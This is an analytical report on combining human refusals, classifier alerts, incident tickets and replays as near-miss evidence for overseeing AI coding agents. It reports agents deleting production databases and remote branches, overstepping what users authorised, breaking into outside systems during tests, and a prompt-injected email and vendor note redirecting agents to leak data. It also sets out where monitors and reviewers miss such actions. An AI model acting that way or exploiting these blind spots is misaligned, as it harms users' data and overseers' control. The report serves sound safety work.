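# Combining near-miss evidence from human approvals, automated monitoring, incident records and simulation in the oversight of AI agents

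## What counts as a near miss, and what the four sources record

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a person's intervention or luck. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals collect reports of near misses, which are usually more common than accidents and often share their causes. AI agents also produce near misses. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and some of these actions would do damage if nothing stopped them. Evidence of a near miss can come from four sources: a person's refusal to approve an action, an automated monitor that flags or blocks it, a written incident record, and a simulation in which engineers reproduce it.

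A refusal is useful immediately because it stops the action, and it can later serve as data for improving the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study aggregate data to retrain or redesign the system. Near-miss evidence matters mostly for systemic oversight, but it is hard to aggregate because refusals, alerts, tickets and simulated failures do not measure the same quantity.

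### Incidents, hazards and false alarms

An incident is an event in which harm, or an actual breach of a boundary, occurred. A hazard is broader. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition, which covers any event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". An agent that holds a database password it doesn't need is a hazard for as long as it has the password, even if nothing ever happens. A near miss, by contrast, happens at a particular moment. A false alarm is a record of an action that would have done no harm.

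*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, includes two cases that help define the terms. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, which counts as an incident. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. The registry codes this case as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody documented harm to a customer. It is good evidence of a hazard, but it doesn't really qualify as a near miss because no customer's data was about to leak.

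Published definitions disagree on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events as incidents, while the OECD and the EU AI Act require harm that has happened. California's SB 53 falls in between because it counts some events that only raise the risk of harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The same event can therefore be an incident under one scheme but not another. The paper lists the border between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems. What companies must report by law is a separate matter, covered in the section on incident records.

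### The branch deletion, and why the border is a counterfactual

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case that illustrates the difficulty. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work, which programmers keep as local copies on their own machines and remote copies on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command.

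Auto mode hands the approval of risky actions to a classifier, a second model that judges each action before it runs. According to Anthropic, the classifier would block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. The same page lists the deletion of remote branches among past entries in the company's internal incident log, and the wording suggests that the branches were actually deleted. Anthropic calls its examples "adapted" from the log, so the details may differ. Although the agent does the same thing in both cases, the logged event is most naturally read as an incident and the version with auto mode on as a near miss.

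If we call the blocked version a near miss, we are therefore claiming that without the block, the deletion would have gone through and somebody would have lost work. That claim may be false. The user may have meant to delete the remote branches, in which case the block was a false alarm. The team may have merged them all months ago, so nobody would have noticed the deletion. Or the server might have rejected the command anyway.

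The record of the block settles none of these questions, and each needs different evidence. The user knows what the request meant, a colleague can check whether the branches held unmerged work, and engineers can test whether the command would have succeeded by running it on a copy of the repository with the safeguard off. The best argument for combining sources is that each can fill in a part of the counterfactual that the others leave open.

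A near miss is harder to record when luck prevents the harm than when a safeguard blocks the action. If the agent had mistyped its pattern so that it matched nothing, no safeguard would have fired, and the only record of the near miss would be a transcript that people might never read.

### Four records of one event

Suppose the branch deletion left a trace in every source.

In its default mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command. If the user refuses, the telemetry records a decision type of "reject" and a decision source such as "user_reject" or "user_abort", according to Anthropic's documentation. Neither field records the user's reason, which may be that they spotted a danger or simply changed their mind. Anthropic also describes an optional tracing feature that times the wait for permission separately from the execution, so a refused command should show a wait with no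 execution after it.

Anthropic documents four verdicts from the automatic classifier in Cowork, an agent in its desktop application: "allow", "block", "no_verdict" and "unavailable". The last two mean that the check produced no usable answer or could not finish, and Cowork then denies the call as a precaution. A check that fails partway through can also end as "block". Counting every denied call as a near miss will therefore include calls denied because of network faults.

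A person writes **the ticket** after the event, and it is the most likely place to find out why the event happened. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, built-in instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools) and cognitive errors by the agent. In the branch case, an investigator might record a vague request, permission to delete on a shared server, and a misread instruction. To test these guesses, the investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, which Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain. Existing forms don't suit near misses well. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose marks the fields for impacted parties, nature of impact and types of harm with an asterisk, but for a near miss there is nothing to enter in them.

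In a replay, engineers restart the agent from the recorded situation, with the same request and a dummy server. If it tried to delete remote branches in 15 of 50 runs, the record would hold those two numbers, the model version and a pointer to the original session. This example is invented. Anthropic does not report replaying the branch case, though it did test its classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a system.

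### What a common record would need

These traces need a shared format before anyone can combine them, and the nine fields below are a proposal for one. Anthropic's telemetry, the template from Sidhu and colleagues and the registry from Kumar and colleagues each cover only some of these fields.

| Field | In the branch case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Episode identifier | One label on the refusal, alert, ticket and replay | One attempted deletion counts as four |
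| Source | Approval, monitoring, incident record or simulation | A simulated deletion passes for a real one |
| Time | When the agent issued the command, and when someone noticed | Nobody can tell whether a fix came before or after the event |
| Model and safeguard version | The agent's model, the classifier's model and its rules | A fall in alerts could mean a safer agent or a weaker monitor |
| Action | The delete command, with its pattern | Reviewers cannot separate a near miss from a false alarm |
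| What stopped it | The user, the classifier, a failed check, luck | Outages look like near misses, and nobody learns which safeguard worked |
| Possible severity | Loss of shared work, and how much the team could recover | A trivial slip counts as much as a wiped database |
| Exposure | Tool calls in the same period, or runs of the replay | Counts cannot become rates |
| Lineage | The session from which engineers built the replay | A copy of an event looks like independent confirmation of it |

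Some of these fields are hard to fill. Cowork attaches a prompt identifier to every event that one user request sets off, which provides most of an episode identifier, but a ticket or a replay will have it only if someone copies it across. (A later section covers how to match records when nobody did.) Event numbers don't always show the order in time, because Cowork restarts its event counter when a session resumes after a pause. The action itself may also be missing. Current versions of Cowork export only metadata unless an administrator chooses otherwise, so a reviewer would learn that the classifier blocked a command but not which command. There are sound privacy reasons for that default, but it makes false alarms very hard to weed out.

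Public records omit what stopped the action more often than they omit any other field. Kumar and colleagues found that their sources did not give the outcome of any safeguard for 390 of the 487 records, about four in five.

Severity deserves its own field because it can hide behind frequency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a formula from classical risk analysis and score an agent's safety as

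safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where a violation is a breach of a set constraint and severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high. An agent that commits ten low-severity violations per 1,000 tasks has a risk term of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. One that commits 2.5 high-severity violations per 1,000 tasks has 0.0025 × 1, exactly the same. Most people would want to treat those two agents differently, and they can do so only if the records keep the two factors apart. For a near miss the severity is also a guess, since it describes harm that did not occur.

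### Exposure, sensitivity and precision

Exposure is the number of actions, sessions or runs in which a near miss could have been seen, and it is the denominator of any near-miss rate. Suppose a team's agents take 4,000 actions in one month and 16,000 in the next, while refused deletions rise from 12 to 24. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 3 per 1,000 actions to 1.5. The logs from Anthropic's Cowork can supply such a denominator because they record whether the user approved each action, rejected it or had already permitted it. The denominator for a monitor's alerts should exclude actions the monitor never checks. For example, Claude Code's auto mode lets file reads and edits inside the project through without consulting the classifier, so including them would make the classifier's alerts look rarer than they are.

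Sensitivity is the share of dangerous actions that a source records. Precision is the share of a source's records that are real near misses. The two are easy to confuse, but one can change without the other.

Anthropic found that its full classifier lets through 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier catches 83 of them and also blocks about 40 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 83%, and its precision is 83 out of 123, or about two thirds. If the agent improves and only 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the classifier catches about 8 and still blocks about 40 harmless ones. Sensitivity stays the same, but precision drops to roughly one in six, so the safer agent produces a higher share of false alerts.

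The 83% figure also covers only dangerous actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic's test used 52 real dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it could not include any that everybody missed. Sensitivity to those is unknown. One way around this is a seeded test, in which the tester inserts a known dangerous item and checks whether the reviewer or monitor catches it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose the detection rate for seeded errors as a routine measure of human review. For tool use, they propose measuring unauthorised attempts or executions per 1,000 tool calls, which accounts for exposure.

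### Where near-miss reporting comes from, and who wants it for AI

The model for near-miss reporting came from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Washington, and investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA opened its confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Similarly, in nuclear power, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 1977 without serious consequences, and the same kind of failure led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. Hospitals took up near-miss reporting largely after the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* of 1999. These industries built a way to learn about causes, not to measure rates. As Kumar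 and colleagues note, NASA warns that its voluntary reports cannot show how often events happen.

Researchers have called steadily since 2025 for the AI field to adopt the practice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggested confidential reporting modelled on aviation's, so that fear for a company's reputation would not suppress reports, and noted that existing schemes take reports only from humans, not from agents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued the same year for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, including near misses. Ezell and colleagues based their framework for agents on industries that already investigate near misses. Kasneci and Kasneci want every AI deployment to institutionalize learning from near misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU's incident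 rules should follow aviation by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators.

No organisation appears to have published a complete system that matches, weights and combines all four sources and then adjusts oversight based on the result. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted near-miss surveillance for AI of any kind. Anthropic's is probably the closest documented practice. It keeps an incident log, it turned employee refusals and later flags into a test set for its classifier, and it added synthetic attacks alongside. It has not described how it matches records of the same event, how much a synthetic case should count relative to a real one, or whether the near-miss rate fell afterwards. Laboratories may well do more internally.

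## Human approvals: what refusals reveal and what they miss

An approval step can leave four kinds of evidence. The person may refuse the action, edit it before it runs, interrupt the agent while it is working, or approve something that later proves to be a mistake. Refusals are the easiest to count but a poor estimate of how many near misses occurred. People refuse plenty of harmless actions, and reviewers approved most of the dangerous commands Anthropic showed them in a test.

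### Refusals, edits, interruptions and regretted approvals

A refusal shows that the agent proposed an action and a person stopped it. We usually learn more from an edit. If the user in the branch example changes the delete command to cover only local branches, the difference between the two commands shows what the user objected to.

Unlike refusals, interruptions are possible even when an agent never asks for permission, but it is unclear how often people watch closely enough to interrupt. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the authors' own employer, Microsoft. These developers said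 they rarely monitored agents in real time and mostly checked the finished work. The interviews took place a year before the survey, and both studies rely on self-reports. One interviewee said that redirecting an agent midway doesn't work, so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A log would show that as an interruption followed by a new request, whether or not the agent was about to do damage.

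Regretted approvals are the hardest to find because the approval log records them as successes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of how common they are. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, rating the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. The share among all sessions, including those not flagged, could be very different. Anthropic also relied on the model's judgement and did not ask users whether they regretted their approvals.

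### Why a refusal may express a preference

Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues intervened more often because the agent was doing the wrong job than because it was doing something dangerous. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These categories overlap, since an agent that misunderstands "clean up old branches" may also destroy somebody's work.

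According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan gives the user much more to disagree with, such as the choice of library or the order of the work, and few of those disagreements concern safety.

Even the 3% of requests that users refuse must mostly reflect preferences if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 would be dangerous and users would refuse 3,000. Even if users caught all 100, only one refusal in 30 would be a near miss.

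A refusal can also cover more than the one action logged. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. If a user refuses one delete command and then another, the user may have meant to rule out deletion altogether, and the two refusals would then belong to one episode. A proposed short menu of reasons ("dangerous", "not what I asked", "changed my mind"), shown when the user refuses, could settle many of these cases, but it would add a click to a step that people already rush.

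### The test with 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command.

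The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes this kind of decline to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after seeing many prompts.

The study's design could have skewed these figures in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm them, and people may read more carefully when their own database is at stake. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated are probably more alert than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one.

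The decline with session length is also less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. A tester who approves everything without reading will also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers each figure is based on. For the overall rate, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

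Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the study when it announced that its classifier was replacing human approval as the default. It reported in the same announcement that the classifier had blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic telling a conference audience, before the company had released the data, that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". This doesn't make the result false, but it would be unwise to treat 13.6% as a general rate for human reviewers until someone independent repeats the test on people's own projects.

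A high approval rate alone does not establish that users are fatigued. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In an August article, it put the figure at 97% and interpreted so high a rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. But a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so distinguishing careful review from reflexive clicking requires a test with known dangers.

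### What attentive reviewers miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a different kind of review. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied checks in two others, and code that passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

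Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, about 39%. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, since the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, and in five they produced output that revealed the defect but failed to recognise it.

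Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, so asking reviewers how sure they are would do little to separate sound approvals from careless ones. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. For permission prompts, the closest equivalent is the time the agent spends waiting for an answer, which Claude Code's optional tracing can record, but a long wait may mean that the user was away rather than reading carefully.

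A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The study concerns bugs in finished code, so its 39% cannot serve as an estimate of the share of dangerous commands that people refuse. The share of defects resolved also ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, and the sensitivity of people reviewing permission prompts probably varies by task too.

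### Sessions with no refusals to count

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, so they produce no refusals whatever the agent does. Sessions that do ask for permission also have gaps. As of June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run anything through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits any command.

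The missing data matter more if bypassed sessions are riskier than the rest, and there are reasons to suspect that they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports. We can't turn this into a rate without knowing how many sessions used automatic approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often. So did developers of safety-critical systems, for six of the seven types of action.

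However, some people skip the checks because little can go wrong. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues let agents act without approval mainly on prototypes, and one described working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. Approval records cannot show whether a bypassed session ran in a sandbox or on a production server. That information has to come from a source that still works when approval prompts are off, such as a monitor or an incident record.

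The gap is likely to grow. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. People will therefore probably refuse fewer actions even if agents become no safer. Claude Code still returns to manual approval when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so many of the remaining prompts will come from unusual sessions in which the classifier has already blocked several actions. A company that compares refusal rates from before and after the switch will learn very little about its agents.

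### Correcting a refusal count for missed dangers

Suppose a team reviews a month of refusals and confirms that 30 of them stopped a dangerous action. If it knows the sensitivity of its reviewers, it can estimate how many dangerous requests they saw:

dangerous requests = confirmed dangerous refusals ÷ sensitivity.

The results from Anthropic's testers give three possible answers.

| Sensitivity | Basis | Dangerous requests | Of which approved |
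|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Testers early in a session | About 176 | About 146 |
| 13.6% | All testers | About 221 | About 191 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 600 | 570 |

The calculation assumes that the 30 refusals concern 30 separate actions, not an agent retrying the same one, and that every dangerous request reached a prompt. If a quarter of the team's requests bypassed the prompts and were just as likely to be dangerous, the middle estimate would rise from 221 to about 294. With 221 dangerous requests and a sensitivity of 13.6%, the team could also easily see anywhere from 20 to 40 refusals by chance.

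The most doubtful assumption is that the team's reviewers resemble Anthropic's testers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a set of requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe ones. At that rate, 30 refusals would imply only 67 dangerous requests, and the choice of study changes the estimate by a factor of nine. People who see an unsafe request in every second prompt are bound to be more suspicious than people who see one per session, so the lower refusal rates are probably closer to those in ordinary work.

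The correction is still worth making, because raw counts can show the wrong trend. Suppose refusals of dangerous requests fall from 30 in one month to 15 in the next, while longer sessions reduce sensitivity from 17% to 5%. The estimated number of dangerous requests rises from 176 to 300, although the agent appears to be improving when judged by the refusal log alone.

No correction can show what the missed requests were, either. People presumably catch the most obvious commands, so the 30 confirmed refusals may be a poor guide to the causes or severity of the rest.

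### Seeded tests of reviewers

A team can measure its own reviewers' sensitivity instead of borrowing a figure from another study. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose doing this with seeded tests and call the planted errors canaries. A missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's tester study was in effect a seeded test, run once on hired testers, but routine testing of working reviewers is still a proposal.

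Anthropic's design does this safely by changing only the text of the prompt, so no dangerous command runs if the reviewer approves it. The test should also record how many prompts came before, since the reviewer's sensitivity may depend on that number. It should vary the kind of danger too, since a reviewer who spots a deleted database may overlook a leaked password. Refusals of seeded prompts should be labelled in the log so that they aren't counted as near misses.

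If the true catch rate is around 14%, a team needs about 180 seeded prompts to estimate it to within five percentage points. That is feasible for a department but not for one person, who would soon learn to expect them. The results from Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that, if a visible failure sharpens attention for the next task, telling reviewers they have just missed a seeded prompt may briefly raise the sensitivity the test is meant to measure. It would be safer to hold the feedback until the end of the session.

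Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim at it. A reviewer whose job depends on catching canaries (harmful requests planted as tests) can refuse more often, which would raise measured sensitivity but fill the log with false alarms. Results from seeded tests should therefore always include refusals of harmless requests alongside the catch rate.

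Teams that train agents on approvals have another reason to run such tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training on their approvals can reward confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

### Would better approval prompts give better evidence?

One could argue that these figures reflect badly designed approval prompts rather than a limit of human attention. Hossain and colleagues offer the best evidence for this. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so even an alert reviewer cannot see the danger from an ordinary approval prompt.

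Eighty volunteers were assigned to four versions of the prompt, and each made 12 decisions. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The rate was lowest, at 24.2%, when the prompt gave the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in plain words, for example that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows.

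Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the consequence statement. Correct and mistaken refusals rose by roughly the same proportion, so a refusal was no more reliable as a sign of danger, but people approved far fewer dangerous requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the extra benefit of the consequence statement over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no extra benefit.

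The better prompt also raised the median decision time from 16.3 seconds to 33.2 seconds, which would add almost half an hour over 100 prompts. Each person made only twelve decisions, too few to show whether the benefit lasts once people tire. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that better tools help, but that no interface fully solves the fatigue of long sessions.

Asking people to write rules in advance may not help either. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or review by a model, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

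A more promising option is to ask for approval less often and show more each time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all the changes together for review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such side-by-side changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets, though this may be because careful people do both. Batching suits work that the user can undo, but a deletion on a shared server still needs its own prompt before it runs.

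## Automated monitoring: alerts, misses and false alarms

Automated monitors can cover sessions in which nobody sees an approval prompt, and fatigue doesn't affect them. When Anthropic ran its classifier on the dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 testers, the block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. But alerts are hard to interpret, because dangerous actions are so rare that most alerts will usually be false. A monitor's miss rate is also hard to measure.

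### Blocking an action or reviewing a session

A blocking check, which judges an action before it runs, is one form of real-time failure detection. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses that term for automated systems that monitor an agent as it acts and either stop it or bring in a person. In offline monitoring, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes it, a model reads transcripts of what an agent has already done and flags suspicious activity for human reviewers.

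When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the denial with a reason and usually tries something else. The blocked action is logged but never runs, so it is a candidate near miss. An offline monitor has more context because it reads the whole session, but by then the action has run. If the agent from the earlier example deletes the remote branches and a monitor flags the session twenty minutes later, the alert probably records an incident. It records a near miss only if something else prevented the harm, such as the server rejecting the command. Adding blocks and offline alerts together therefore mixes prevented harm with actual harm.

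OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole session while it runs and can pause it. OpenAI built it after finding that a long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the agent may continue, so a pause can produce both an alert and a person's judgment of it.

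### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026.

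| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage makes the product usable, because the first stage alone would block one harmless action in twelve, which few people would tolerate. But the second stage also discards evidence, since about 60% of the overeager actions that the full classifier let through had set off the first stage. A team that wants to learn from near misses could log the flags that the second stage clears as a separate, weaker kind of record, although Anthropic does not describe doing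 so.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

### What 52 cases can establish

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The synthetic test gives a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but covers only attempts to send data out of a system.

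The origin of the 52 cases is a bigger problem than their number. They came from employees' refusals and later flags, so the test set has the biases of both sources. Refusals over-represent dangers that a person can recognise from a prompt, while later flags over-represent actions that left visible damage or matched what somebody was looking for. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

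Anthropic's test with human reviewers illustrates how much such selection can matter. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The reviewers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, leaving 110 that neither caught.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers refused | 137 | 6 | 96% |
| Testers approved | 800 | 110 | 88% |
| All commands | 937 | 116 | 89% |

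The classifier missed 11% of all the commands in this test, and Willison pointed out that auto mode would not have prevented these. If Anthropic had tested the classifier only on commands that people refused, it would have measured a miss rate of 4%. That would have made the classifier look better than it was, even though every command in the test was clearly dangerous.

The table also shows that the two safeguards tend to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' and classifier's errors were unrelated, we would expect the testers to have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught six. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

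### The test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found a far higher miss rate. The researchers wrote 128 prompts for routine work on software infrastructure. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which resources the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

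The miss rate was higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because 36.8% of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did evaluate, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests with unclear limits, and Anthropic had found that most of its classifier's misses involved a mistake about what the user had authorised. The standard for counting an action as an overstep also differed. Anthropic's cases were actions that somebody had objected to, while the benchmark includes oversteps that a user might never notice or mind. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not claim to contradict Anthropic.

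A monitor's false-positive rate is just as important for near-miss evidence. Among the 160 actions it judged, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and 29.7% of the dangerous ones, so a block was almost no help in telling whether one of these actions was dangerous.

These results make it hard to give a single sensitivity for the classifier. If a tenth of a team's dangerous actions resembled those in the benchmark and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, the overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 23%. If half resembled the benchmark, it would be 49%. A team would need to know its own mix of dangerous actions to tell which figure applies. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since both tests.

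Some dangers don't appear in the request or the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes two cases in which auto mode, running with a different model as its classifier, allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. One command also overwrote source code, and the other deleted three database tables. The paper's alternative is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed. With that report, the approver blocked both commands, and the agent then completed both tasks safely. The median approval took about three seconds.

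### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that agents make 100,000 tool calls that reach the classifier, and 20 of them are dangerous. At Anthropic's published error rates,

true alerts = 20 × 0.83 ≈ 17

false alerts = 99,980 × 0.004 ≈ 400

precision = 17 ÷ (17 + 400) ≈ 4%.

The figure of 20 dangerous calls is an assumption. With 200, precision would be about 29%, and with two it would be about 0.4%. Uncertainty about the miss rate matters much less here, since raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% only lowers precision from just over 4% to just over 3%.

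Low precision is tolerable in a safeguard because, according to Anthropic, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. It is a much bigger problem when the alerts are used as evidence. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, reviewing 417 alerts takes about 35 hours and finds 17 near misses. Counting alerts without reviewing them doesn't work either. If dangerous calls doubled from 20 to 40, the expected number of alerts would rise only from 417 to 433, which is less than the ordinary variation from one period to the next.

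If a second check kept 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 15 true and 20 false alerts would remain, and precision would rise to 43%. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both are similar models reading the same transcript.

Severe incidents are even harder to find. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. An earlier search had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts, so even a perfect classifier would not have found that incident.

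Auto-review, OpenAI's blocking check for its coding agent Codex, does not review most of the agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 ran inside a sandbox without review. Auto-review reviewed the other 720 and denied seven, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions. After these denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

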